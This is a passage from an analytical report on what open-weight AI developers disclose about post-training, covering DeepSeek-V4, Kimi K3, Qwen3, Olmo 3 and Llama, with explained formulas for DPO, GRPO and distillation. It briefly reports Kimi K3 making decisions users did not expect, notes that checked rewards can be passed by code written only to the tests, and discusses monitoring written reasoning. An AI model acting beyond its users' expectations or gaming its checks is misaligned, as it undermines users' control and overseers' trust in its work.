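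DeepSeek began post-training DeepSeek-V4 by training a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions. Each specialist went through supervised fine-tuning on "high-quality, domain-specific data" and then reinforcement learning with prompts from its field. DeepSeek doesn't say how many examples or prompts it used for any specialist, or where the fine-tuning answers came from. They could have come from hired experts, older DeepSeek models, someone else's model or all three.

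DeepSeek discloses slightly more about human labelling. For tasks with no automatic check, it wrote or collected rubrics (lists of what a good answer should contain) and had the model grade answers against them. It says this took "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", which suggests that people labelled far less than developers usually need to train a separate reward model. But DeepSeek gives no number, so "minimal" could mean a few hundred labels or a hundred thousand. It also doesn't explain whether people or models wrote the rubrics, which determine what the training rewards.

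DeepSeek doesn't say whether it used real or invented conversations to train V4 for several small jobs inside its chatbot. These include writing a title for a conversation, deciding whether a question needs a web search and composing the search query. Real user conversations would be ideal training material for this, but invented ones would also work.

Moonshot discloses more about where Kimi K3's fine-tuning examples came from. According to Neurohive, the dataset favours long records of agents completing complex tasks. Specialised models from earlier Kimi generations produced these records, and Moonshot then checked them in several stages, with people involved in the annotation. Much of this material is therefore synthetic, and Moonshot identifies at least the model family that generated it.

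The same summary describes how Moonshot made tasks for reinforcement learning. Agents used web search to build a map of subjects, working down from broad fields such as chemistry to narrow topics such as code for graphics chips. Moonshot sampled points from this map, turned them into keywords, retrieved matching papers, blog posts and code repositories, and generated tasks from that material. This method can produce a very large number of tasks without anyone writing them by hand. The unanswered questions about web data also apply to post-training, because every generated task depends on documents that someone else wrote.

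Both developers give figures for the sandboxes, or isolated computers, in which agents practise. Moonshot created 51,219,741 sandboxes from 1,505,678 images (saved set-ups of files and software) during the training and testing of Kimi K3. That is an average of about 34 sandboxes per image. DeepSeek reports that one of its clusters can run hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once.

An agent may attempt the same task dozens of times, with a new sandbox for each attempt, and several tasks can share one image, so these figures do not show how many training tasks there were. Moonshot's totals also include testing. The 1.5 million images suggest that Kimi K3 worked in a wide range of set-ups, but the number of tasks of each type would be far more useful for working out what the model had practised.

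### Synthetic data and its teachers

A model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's mistakes, phrasing and reasons for refusing, along with its skills. If the model that wrote the data was itself trained on questions from a public test, its worked answers can pass those questions on. A laboratory that reached a good score with its own methods can probably do so again on its next model, while one that relied on a stronger rival's answers may need continued access to that rival's model. The source of the data also matters legally to users, because companies that sell access to closed models commonly forbid customers from using the output to train competing models.

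DeepSeek and Moonshot are both open about one kind of teacher. After training its specialists, DeepSeek merged the skills of more than ten of them into a single model through on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answer, and training then moves its probabilities for each token closer to the teacher's. DeepSeek minimises this quantity:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

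Here π_θ is the student, π_{E_i} is one of the N specialists, and D_KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from that specialist's. The weight w_i sets how much each specialist counts, much as the data mixture sets how much each data source counts in pre-training. DeepSeek gives the formula but not the values of the weights or a full list of the specialists.

The method still limits which models could have been the teachers. DeepSeek compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and its software loads each teacher's weights to calculate them. Nobody outside Anthropic can do that with a closed model such as Claude. Moonshot used a similar final stage for Kimi K3, with nine teachers covering three domains at three levels of reasoning effort. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes all nine as built in-house. Moonshot's version needs the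 teacher's probability for each token the student writes, which ordinary text output doesn't include.

If either company copied a closed rival, it almost certainly did so earlier, in the fine-tuning examples or the mid-training data. Copying at those stages requires only text that can be collected through an ordinary account.

The American government has made this kind of accusation against Moonshot. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of Anthropic's Fable model, according to Forkast. Anthropic had earlier publicly made its own accusations, involving roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, dates from 22 July, five days before Moonshot published the Kimi K3 report. The entry also covers a separate allegation that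 Moonshot used Nvidia chips banned under American export rules.

Moonshot's technical report says that earlier Kimi models produced the agent records and that in-house specialist models were the teachers for the final distillation. If that account is complete, Kimi K3 learned mainly from Moonshot's own systems. The account and the accusation could also both be true, because an earlier Kimi model might have trained on Claude's answers and then taught Kimi K3, or the fine-tuning set might include other examples besides the agent records. Outsiders can't settle this from the report. Anthropic's records of the suspicious accounts and Moonshot's records of where each batch of data came from would help.

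The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* found some support for the accusation in Kimi K3's weak results on hacking tests. This is plausible because Anthropic's and OpenAI's models refuse many hacking tasks, so a model trained on their answers would see few examples of working attacks. But the weak results could have other causes, such as too little practice. Moonshot's next model became very good at writing attacks after more reinforcement learning, which makes lack of practice at least as likely an explanation.

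### The hacking data removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot documented one data decision for Kimi K3.1 Pro far better than the rest. The company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training continued. It traced the improvement to security-related text in the general mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Before releasing the weights, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

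It then measured the effect with an internal test. The tasks involve recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the usual protections switched on. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and it succeeds if it makes the program run code of its choice. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81.0% for the released version.

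The drop of 9.5 points doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Allowing three attempts also makes the effect look smaller. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the scores would correspond to single-try success rates of about 54% and 43%. These figures are only illustrative, because real tasks vary in difficulty.

Maier points out that even after the filtering, the released model is substantially stronger than its predecessor, Kimi K3, at writing attacks. Some of the improvement therefore apparently came from general coding practice or from security material that remained. Moonshot describes removing data only from mid-training and reinforcement learning, so security material may have remained in the pre-training data.

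Maier comments that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. That seems too generous, because the reinforcement learning included security tasks. But he is right that launch posts rarely include a comparison with and without the data, and that such a comparison is useful. Few developers who claim to filter dangerous material publish what the filter achieved.

Moonshot changed both stages together, so readers can't tell whether the text or the exercises mattered more. Maier's account doesn't say how much data Moonshot removed or how the two versions scored on ordinary programming. Other developers would want those scores to see how much the filtering reduced useful coding ability before trying it themselves. The test is also Moonshot's own, so outsiders can't reproduce the 90.5% and 81.0%, and they can't compare the two versions directly unless Moonshot releases the unfiltered one.

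Outsiders can test the released version on other tasks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the model matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, on three new simulated networks built for hacking tests. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level. The result fits Moonshot's stated aim of keeping its open weights behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also confirms that the model retained a great deal of hacking ability despite the filtering.

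One advantage of removing data over training a model to refuse is that it is harder to undo. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away with fairly little work, but teaching the model what it never learned takes suitable data and more work. Moonshot's figures suggest that this protection is limited when the model is already very good at programming.

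## What do they say about preference optimisation and reinforcement learning?

Two developers who start from the same base model and prompts can still produce assistants that behave differently, because the training method and the reward determine which answers become more likely. Release documents usually name the method, often only by its initials. The name helps a reader who knows what the method does and which choices it leaves to the developer.

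### Reward models trained on human choices

Developers of the first widely used chat assistants relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual formula turns the scores of two answers into a prediction:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores 1.5 and answer B scores 0.5, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. This prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

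The developer then trains the main model towards high scores, traditionally with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and tries to maximise this quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. The second term penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from before this stage. A small β lets the model move further, which gives it more room both to improve and to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

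A reader needs to know how many comparisons people made, who those people were and what instructions they followed. If one company tells its labellers to mark down any answer that might cause harm, and another tells them to put helpfulness first, the first company's model will probably refuse more often, even if every other setting is identical. The reward model's accuracy on choices it wasn't trained on is also useful, because a reward model that predicts only 60% of them correctly is a poor guide for training.

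### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023 as a way to do without the separate reward model. The developer collects prompts, each with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, and trains the main model on the pairs by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

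The function σ, as above, turns a difference in scores into a probability. Each log-ratio compares the model in training with the reference model, and a positive value means the answer has become more likely.

In an example pair with β set to 0.1, the preferred answer has a log-ratio of +2, so it is about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model. The rejected answer has a log-ratio of −1, so it is about 0.37 times as likely. The difference is 3, which multiplied by β gives 0.3. σ(0.3) is about 0.574, so the loss is about 0.55. Before training, both log-ratios were zero and the loss was 0.69, so the model has made some progress on this pair.

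DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 therefore give the same loss as any other pair with a difference of 3, even though both answers have become less likely than under the reference model. Some developers add a second term to the loss to keep the preferred answer's probability up, but readers can't tell whether they did from a document that mentions only "DPO".

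The source of the answers also matters, because if another model wrote them, much of the training may go into text that the model being trained would rarely produce. A usable description would give β, the reference model, any extra loss terms, and the number and origin of the preference pairs.

### GRPO and verifiable rewards

PPO normally needs an extra network to estimate how well an answer is likely to score, so that training can strengthen answers that beat the estimate. That network can be as large as the model itself. DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in 2024, in a paper on mathematical reasoning, and removed the extra network. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

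$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

A_i is the advantage of answer i. Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a limit on how much one update can change their probabilities.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a maths problem, and two are correct. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0. Subtracting the mean (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.433) gives each correct answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so GRPO reinforces a correct answer more strongly when fewer answers in the group are correct.

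When all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. For a problem the model solves one time in 20, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answer. Two developers can therefore use GRPO with identical settings and get very different results because one has picked problems of the right difficulty.

The reward in this example is verifiable. Automatic checks of answers and code require few resources and give consistent results, but they cover only what their designers thought to test. A solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning receives the full reward, and so does a program written to pass the particular tests. Readers would need to know how strict the checks were and whether the developer also rewarded or penalised length, format or language.

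### Rubrics and generative reward models

No program can check whether a condolence letter is tactful, so for such tasks a developer can have a model grade answers against a rubric. If the rubric lists four things a good summary of a medical paper should contain, an answer with three of them might score 0.75. A conventional reward model outputs only a number (a scalar), while a generative reward model writes an assessment before giving its score, so it can apply a different rubric to each prompt.

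Moonshot's report *Kimi K2* describes an early case of a large open-weight model trained with both verifiable rewards and what Moonshot called a self-critique rubric reward, in which the model evaluated its own outputs.

Training with rubric-based rewards can produce large gains. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mehta and colleagues used such rewards to train GLM-4.6 on CoreCraft, a set of customer-support tasks. After one pass through the training tasks, the model's score on unseen CoreCraft tasks rose by 11.4 percentage points. It also gained 7.4 points on another customer-service benchmark and 6.8 on Toolathlon, which includes unrelated work such as synchronising databases. The share of tasks it solved in all three attempts rose from 9.3% to 17.6%.

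The improvement carried over to other benchmarks, so it is less likely that the model had only learned to score well with one judge. How much the rubrics contributed is less clear, because practice on realistic agent tasks might have helped even with a cruder reward. Measuring their effect would require a second run on the same tasks with a different reward.

A generative reward model can also share the weaknesses of the model it judges, especially when one network both writes and scores the answers. If the network has wrongly learned that a drug is safe in pregnancy, it may write that claim and then score it highly. Documents would be much more informative if developers published some of the rubrics and reported how often the reward model's judgments matched people's.

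### On-policy distillation

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. In a wrong solution of 10,000 tokens, even the thousands of tokens before the first mistake get the same negative value as the rest. On-policy distillation gives separate feedback on each token by comparing the student's probabilities with the teacher's at each point in the student's own answer.

The usual measure of the distance between them is the reverse KL divergence. Suppose three tokens are possible at some point. The student gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the teacher gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The divergence is

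$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.6} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.3} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.59$$

The last token contributes most, because the student gives it a high probability and the teacher doesn't. "Reverse" means that the student's probabilities are the weights, so the student is penalised mainly for putting probability on tokens that the teacher considers unlikely.

A version that needs less computation uses only the token that the student wrote. Its signal is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, which here would be +1.10, 0 or −1.61 depending on the token. These values are right on average but noisy. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* that the noise often makes training unstable, and it uses the whole vocabulary instead. For Kimi K3, Moonshot kept a version of the single-token signal and capped its magnitude, according to ArXivIQ's summary of Moonshot AI's report.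 With a cap of 1, for example, −1.61 would become −1.

Alibaba's 2025 technical report on Qwen3 contains the best published comparison of distillation and reinforcement learning in an open-weight release. Alibaba applied each method to the same 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 55.0 to 67.6 and took 17,920 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation from a larger model raised it from 55.0 to 74.4 and took 1,800 GPU-hours. The distillation figure excludes the compute used to create the larger model, so the saving applies only to a developer that already has one.

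The method has since spread to much larger models. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) notes that Nvidia trained the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then used several teachers in this way.

Models with higher benchmark scores are not always better teachers for distillation. In *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026) varied only the teacher, keeping the student and training recipe fixed. Teachers of the student's own size that had gone through further reinforcement learning produced substantial gains, while larger teachers from the student's family produced very little, despite higher benchmark scores. Hong and colleagues attribute part of this gap to where each teacher's predictions differed most from the student's. For the successful teachers, the largest differences were mainly at the openings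 of sentences and at decisions about how to proceed. For the larger teachers, they were mainly in technical content in the middle of sentences.

They also found that a weak student can get worse. It learns to imitate the teacher at individual tokens while its answers drift into text that the teacher can't correct. Training the student on the teacher's own answers first made the later distillation much more effective, even when this barely changed the student's accuracy. The experiments used small models and competition mathematics, so the size of these effects may differ in a model like Kimi K3. The results still suggest that a developer should state which teachers it used, how they are related to the student, and what training the student had beforehand.

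### DeepSeek-V4's post-training, step by step

DeepSeek used nearly all these methods for its V4 models. It kept most of the process from V3.2 but used on-policy distillation instead of the mixed reinforcement learning stage, which had covered several kinds of task together.

DeepSeek trained the specialist for each field with fine-tuning and then GRPO, using rewards specific to that field. It also trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort by changing the penalty for long answers and the amount of text the model could use. The released models have three modes, Non-think, Think High and Think Max, which DeepSeek tested on reasoning and knowledge tasks with context limits of about 8,000, 128,000 and 384,000 tokens respectively.

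Think Max also has an instruction at the start of the prompt, which DeepSeek prints in full. It calls for "Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted" and tells the model to write out every step. The difference in scores between Think High and Think Max therefore reflects both training and prompting.

For tasks with easily checked answers, DeepSeek used rules and test cases. For other tasks, it replaced the scalar reward model with a generative one that uses rubrics. The model being trained judges its own answers, and DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to both its judging and its answering. DeepSeek says this produces "highly robust scoring", but gives no figures alongside the claim. The obvious test would have been to compare this judge with a scalar reward model or with a judge that had separate weights.

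The last step merged the specialists into one model through on-policy distillation. According to DeepSeek, the student learns from whichever specialist teacher suits the task, such as the mathematics specialist for a mathematics problem. DeepSeek's formula is a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences with one fixed weight per teacher, so it doesn't show how teachers are matched to tasks. However, DeepSeek sorts the training examples by teacher so that it loads each teacher's final layer only once per batch, which implies that each example has an assigned teacher. The rule for assigning teachers remains unclear, and it would matter for a prompt that involves both mathematics and code.

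| Step | What DeepSeek specifies | What it only names or refers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of specialists | Separate training for each field, starting from the base model | The examples, described as "high-quality" and specific to the field |
| Reinforcement learning | GRPO; three modes of reasoning effort | Hyperparameters, which it calls close to those in two earlier papers; size of the length penalties |
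| Rewards for hard-to-check tasks | One network that both answers and judges; rubrics | Content of the rubrics; number of human annotations |
| Distillation | Objective; use of the full vocabulary; more than ten teachers | Weight of each teacher; starting point of the student |
| Infrastructure | Number formats, storage of teacher outputs, recovery from interruptions | Underlying software from V3.2 |

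The missing information about the student's starting point matters more than it seems to, because preparation mattered a lot in the experiments by Hong and colleagues. The missing hyperparameters matter less, because a reader can get a fair idea of them from the earlier papers, though "closely aligned" leaves room for changes.

DeepSeek's account is most precise about infrastructure, and some of those details can affect the model's behaviour. DeepSeek's cluster can interrupt any job at any time. If the system restarted interrupted answers from the beginning, short answers would be more likely to finish, and the model would learn to write shorter ones. For example, if the chance of interruption were 1% per thousand tokens, a 2,000-token answer would finish without interruption 98% of the time, and a 60,000-token answer only 55% of the time. DeepSeek avoids this by saving every token as the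 model writes it and resuming from the same place.

### Kimi K3, GLM-5, Qwen3 and gpt-oss

The methods in other releases overlap with DeepSeek's. Moonshot AI distilled Kimi K3 from nine teacher models trained with reinforcement learning on general, agent and coding tasks. Tim Rots, a programmer who has rebuilt much of the system as open code, lists a generative reward model for agent tasks among the methods in the Kimi K3 report.

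Long agent tasks can leave most of the machines idle, for example when 63 attempts in a batch finish in ten minutes and one takes two hours. Moonshot addressed this by pausing unfinished attempts and continuing them later. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* reports that saving a sandbox's state takes 133 milliseconds and restoring it takes 49.

Z.ai describes a related solution in its report, *GLM 5*. It had trained agents for GLM-4.5 with repeated self-distillation and rewards for the final outcome. For GLM-5, it developed asynchronous reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from finished attempts while others are still running. The weights may be updated several times during a long attempt, so some of the training data comes from outdated weights. How much delay the developer allows and how it corrects for that delay can affect the result as much as the choice of algorithm.

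The Qwen3 report, from May 2025, describes four stages of post-training for the larger models: fine-tuning on long worked solutions, GRPO on reasoning problems, more fine-tuning to combine quick answers with long reasoning, and reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of general task. The GRPO stage used only 3,995 problems, yet the largest model's AIME score rose from 70.1 to 85.1 over 170 training steps. This suggests that careful selection of problems can matter more than volume. Alibaba may have trained its newer Qwen3.8 models differently.

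OpenAI's August 2025 model card for gpt-oss gives little detail about its reinforcement learning. OpenAI compares the process to the techniques it used for o3, a closed model whose training it has not described in detail. It does state that it did not directly supervise the model's written reasoning. Someone who monitors that reasoning for signs of bad behaviour can therefore trust it a little more, since OpenAI didn't train the model to make it look acceptable.

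The checklist below sets what a reader needs against what these four developers state.

| Item | What a reader needs | What the developers state |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | The objective and any changes to the standard version | Moonshot: reinforcement learning, then distillation with a capped signal. Z.ai: asynchronous training for agents. Alibaba: GRPO. OpenAI: techniques similar to those for o3 |
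| Reward source | Which tasks use checks, rubrics or a reward model | Moonshot: a generative reward model for agent tasks. Alibaba: rules, a model that compares answers with a reference, and a reward model. OpenAI: no supervision of written reasoning |
| Preference data | Number of comparisons and origin of the answers | Alibaba: human preferences, but no number |
| Labellers | Who they were and what instructions they had | Moonshot: people helped to annotate agent records. Alibaba: annotators checked answers to hard problems |
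| Prompt counts | Number for each kind of task | Alibaba: 3,995 for the reasoning stage. Moonshot: about 1.5 million sandbox images, which is not a count of tasks |
| Hyperparameters | Group size, penalties, learning rate, length of training | Alibaba: 170 steps for the reasoning stage of its largest model |
| Compute | Post-training separately from pre-training | Alibaba: GPU-hours for one small model. OpenAI: 2.1 million GPU-hours for training the larger model, with no separate figure for reinforcement learning |
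| Ablations | The effect of changing one component | Alibaba: distillation against reinforcement learning, and scores after each later stage |

Alibaba reports scores after each stage, which shows some declines that a table of final scores would not. In the reasoning mode of its 32-billion-parameter model, results on the AIME and a programming benchmark fell slightly during the last two stages, while general skills improved. Alibaba says it accepted this trade-off.

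### Meta's disclosures from Llama 2 to Llama 4

Meta once published more about human preferences than any of these four developers. Its July 2023 Llama 2 paper reported more than 1.4 million comparisons by Meta's own annotators and 27,540 examples for supervised fine-tuning. The annotators also rated how much better the preferred answer was on a four-point scale. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety and showed how their accuracy changed with more data. It described five versions of the chat model and gave the main PPO settings, including a β of 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones. It did not release the comparisons, so outsiders couldn't repeat the process.

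In the Llama 3 paper, from July 2024, Meta described six rounds of post-training. In each round, it trained a reward model, used that model to select the best of 10 to 30 answers for fine-tuning, and then applied DPO. It reported a β of 0.1, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a weight of 0.2 for an extra term that stops preferred answers from becoming less likely. It also reported that it had tried PPO, but that DPO needed less computation and worked better.

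In the Llama 3 paper, Meta gave the exact loss function but no longer gave the number of preference comparisons. It published only the share in each category, such as about 82% for general English and 7% for coding.

Llama 4 came out in April 2025 with a launch post and a model card but no technical report. Meta named three stages: light supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on answers the model generated during training, and light DPO. It also said it had used Llama models to identify easy examples and removed more than half of the fine-tuning data as a result. It did not report the β used in DPO, describe the rewards, or give the number of human comparisons, which it had published two years earlier.

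The first detail Meta stopped reporting was the size of its preference data, while its description of the algorithm was still improving. Other developers have moved in different directions. DeepSeek, for example, still publishes long reports.

### What a reader can't learn from the algorithm

In most of these releases, the developer describes the algorithm more fully than the data or the rewards. For gpt-oss, OpenAI discloses very little about any of the three, while Alibaba gives more detail than most about its data by reporting the number of reasoning problems. The comparison covers only a few prominent developers, so it can't establish how common the pattern is.

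Rots's project is a practical test of it. He used Moonshot AI's report to write code for the reasoning budgets, the generative reward model and the distillation from several teachers. His post-training code consists of separate functions, with no program that runs the whole stage. His version of the architecture matches the published parameter count to within about 0.1%. But he says he cannot reproduce any of Kimi K3's benchmark scores, because Moonshot's training data and internal tests are not available. Almost no one could afford to train such a large model, either.

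Other developers can still use the published algorithms, for example to make distillation more stable or to recover better from interruptions. The algorithms are much less useful to someone who wants to know why a model behaves as it does, because the GRPO formula is the same whether the reward goes to honest answers, flattering ones or correct sums. Two companies could train a customer-service agent with identical code but different rubrics, one giving points for closing the case quickly and the other for checking before issuing a refund. The agents would treat customers differently, and a reader could not tell this from the description of the algorithm.

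Ablations could narrow the gap, but developers ran them for only 19 of the 73 novelty claims in Türkoğlu's sample. Even a good ablation normally measures benchmark scores, which are weak evidence of a model's tone, caution or willingness to ask questions.

In the Kimi K3 launch post, Moonshot AI warns that the model may show "excessive proactiveness" by making decisions the user didn't expect when it encounters a small problem or an unclear request. Moonshot explains that training put particular emphasis on long, difficult tasks, and advises users to set firmer limits in the instructions.

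This account of a side effect is more candid than those in most launch posts, and the explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it. Perhaps the practice tasks had no user to consult, so the model never learned to ask. Perhaps it could ask, but the reward model gave higher scores to agents that finished without help. Or the habit may have come from the fine-tuning examples, which earlier Kimi models wrote. Each cause would call for a different remedy, so a company that wanted to fine-tune the model for more cautious work would need to see the tasks and the rubrics to choose one.

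## What must a release contain for others to repeat its post-training?

Another team can repeat a post-training run if it has the base model, the fine-tuning examples, the preference pairs, the reinforcement learning prompts, the code that computed the rewards and the exact settings. It also needs the evaluation code to check whether the repeat worked. Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, help it find the stage where its own model began to differ. Very few developers have published all of this.

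### The fullest releases

In November 2024, Ai2 published Tülu 3, an early and influential open recipe for post-training. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and released the data, code and settings for all the training that followed. Ai2 offers it as a guide to post-training on its overview page, *Language models*. But Meta kept its pre-training data private, so outsiders couldn't check what the base models had already learned.

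Ai2 closed that gap with its own Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents models of 7 and 32 billion parameters from the web data to the last training step. Ai2 has since released Olmicro, a set of five small base models, and a research agent with 4 billion parameters, described in *Introducing DR Tulu 2*. Neither is a general assistant, so Olmo 3 is still the better recipe to follow.

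Hugging Face released SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, in July 2025 with its data mixtures, settings and checkpoints. Its post-training used fine-tuning and a variant of DPO but no reinforcement learning. Nvidia publishes the software and recipes for its Nemotron 3 models, but only the data it has the right to redistribute.

The newest large release is K2-Horizon (November 2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi. Its six models range from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, and logs from 58 training runs.

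| Item | Tülu 3 | SmolLM3 | Olmo 3 | Nemotron 3 Nano | K2-Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | No | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes |
| Fine-tuning data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Programs to regenerate it |
| Preference pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | None used for the largest model |
| Reinforcement learning prompts | Yes | No such stage | Yes | Part | Programs and public datasets; some vendor tasks |
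| Training code and settings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checkpoints between stages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Base and final models | Yes |
| Evaluation code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Published data can still take work to use. The K2 Team reused several of Nvidia's datasets, and the team's standard conversion program rejected all 96,050 examples in one dataset because of their format. A fix written for that dataset recovered 86,842 of them.

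Checkpoints are useful for more than repeating a model's post-training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints to find the stage at which a model's answers become more alike. The final weights alone would have been enough to measure this similarity, but not to trace it to a stage.

### Olmo 3 Think, stage by stage

Olmo 3 Think is the version of Olmo 3 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Ai2 pre-trained the 32-billion-parameter base model on 5.5 trillion tokens. Mid-training added 100 billion tokens of selected data, including instructions and worked reasoning. Ai2 ran mid-training twice with different random seeds and averaged the two sets of weights. It then trained the model on a final 100 billion tokens, about a third of them from long documents, to extend the context window to roughly 65,000 tokens.

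The fine-tuning dataset has 2,253,916 examples. A third are mathematics solutions from the public collection OpenThoughts 3, with up to 16 solutions to the same problem. Two open-weight models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote most of the reasoning. Ai2 trained for two passes over the data with batches of 4 million tokens. It tried four learning rates, then averaged the models trained at 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁵.

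Ai2 used direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 200,000 pairs of answers without judging each pair individually. The preferred answer always came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a far weaker model. When Ai2 fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter development model on the preferred answers alone, the model's average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. A team repeating this step would therefore need to know which model wrote the rejected answers as well as which wrote the preferred ones.

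Ai2's DPO run used a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁸, a batch size of 128 pairs and a β of 5. This β isn't comparable to the 0.1 Meta used for Llama 3, because Ai2 divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length. For a 1,000-token answer, Ai2's β is equivalent to 0.005 in the standard formula, so setting β to 5 in a standard DPO program would produce a very different run.

Reinforcement learning used 104,869 prompts, with 30,186 each for mathematics and precise instructions, 23,110 for code and 21,387 for general chat. Programs checked the mathematics, instruction and code answers, and Qwen3 32B graded the chat answers. At each step the model wrote eight answers to each of 128 prompts. Ai2 used GRPO without the KL penalty and without dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of the eight answers are correct, each correct one therefore gets an advantage of 0.75, compared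 with 1.73 under the standard formula.

Ai2 stopped after 750 steps for the first release. It then continued the run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think in December 2025. These are Ai2's own scores for the model at each point, with Qwen3 32B for comparison:

| Test | Fine-tuning | DPO | 750 steps | 2,300 steps | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
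| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| GPQA (science) | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 75.6 |

DPO improved mathematics, programming and chat scores but slightly hurt instruction following. The long reinforcement learning run more than made up for that loss, but the chat score fell back to exactly its level after fine-tuning. The IFBench gain is less impressive than it looks because some of the training prompts used constraints from IFBench's companion training set, so the model had trained on the same kind of task. Readers can discover this because Ai2 published the source of every prompt.

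Ai2 also tested whether each stage was needed for the 7-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning alone averaged 70.1, adding only DPO gave 72.7, adding only reinforcement learning gave 71.9, and adding both gave 74.1. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller gaps are uncertain.

### Rebuilding DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, with a report but without training data or code. The report described the training stages, the use of the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, and the rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. It listed about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others in the fine-tuning data. Anyone who wanted to repeat the work had to find their own prompts and guess most of the settings.

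The clearest test is a March 2025 paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University on a method called DAPO. DeepSeek had reported 47 points on AIME 2024 after applying reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-32B, a public base model. ByteDance and Tsinghua started from the same base, used plain GRPO and got 30. They then added several techniques one at a time. The largest gain, from 42 to 50, came when they added the last one, dynamic sampling. It discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and draws new ones to fill the batch.

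The team finished above DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps, but with a different recipe. The 17-point gap at the start is therefore a fairer measure of how much DeepSeek's report had left out. The team released its code and about 17,000 problems, and Ai2 later used some of both in Olmo 3.

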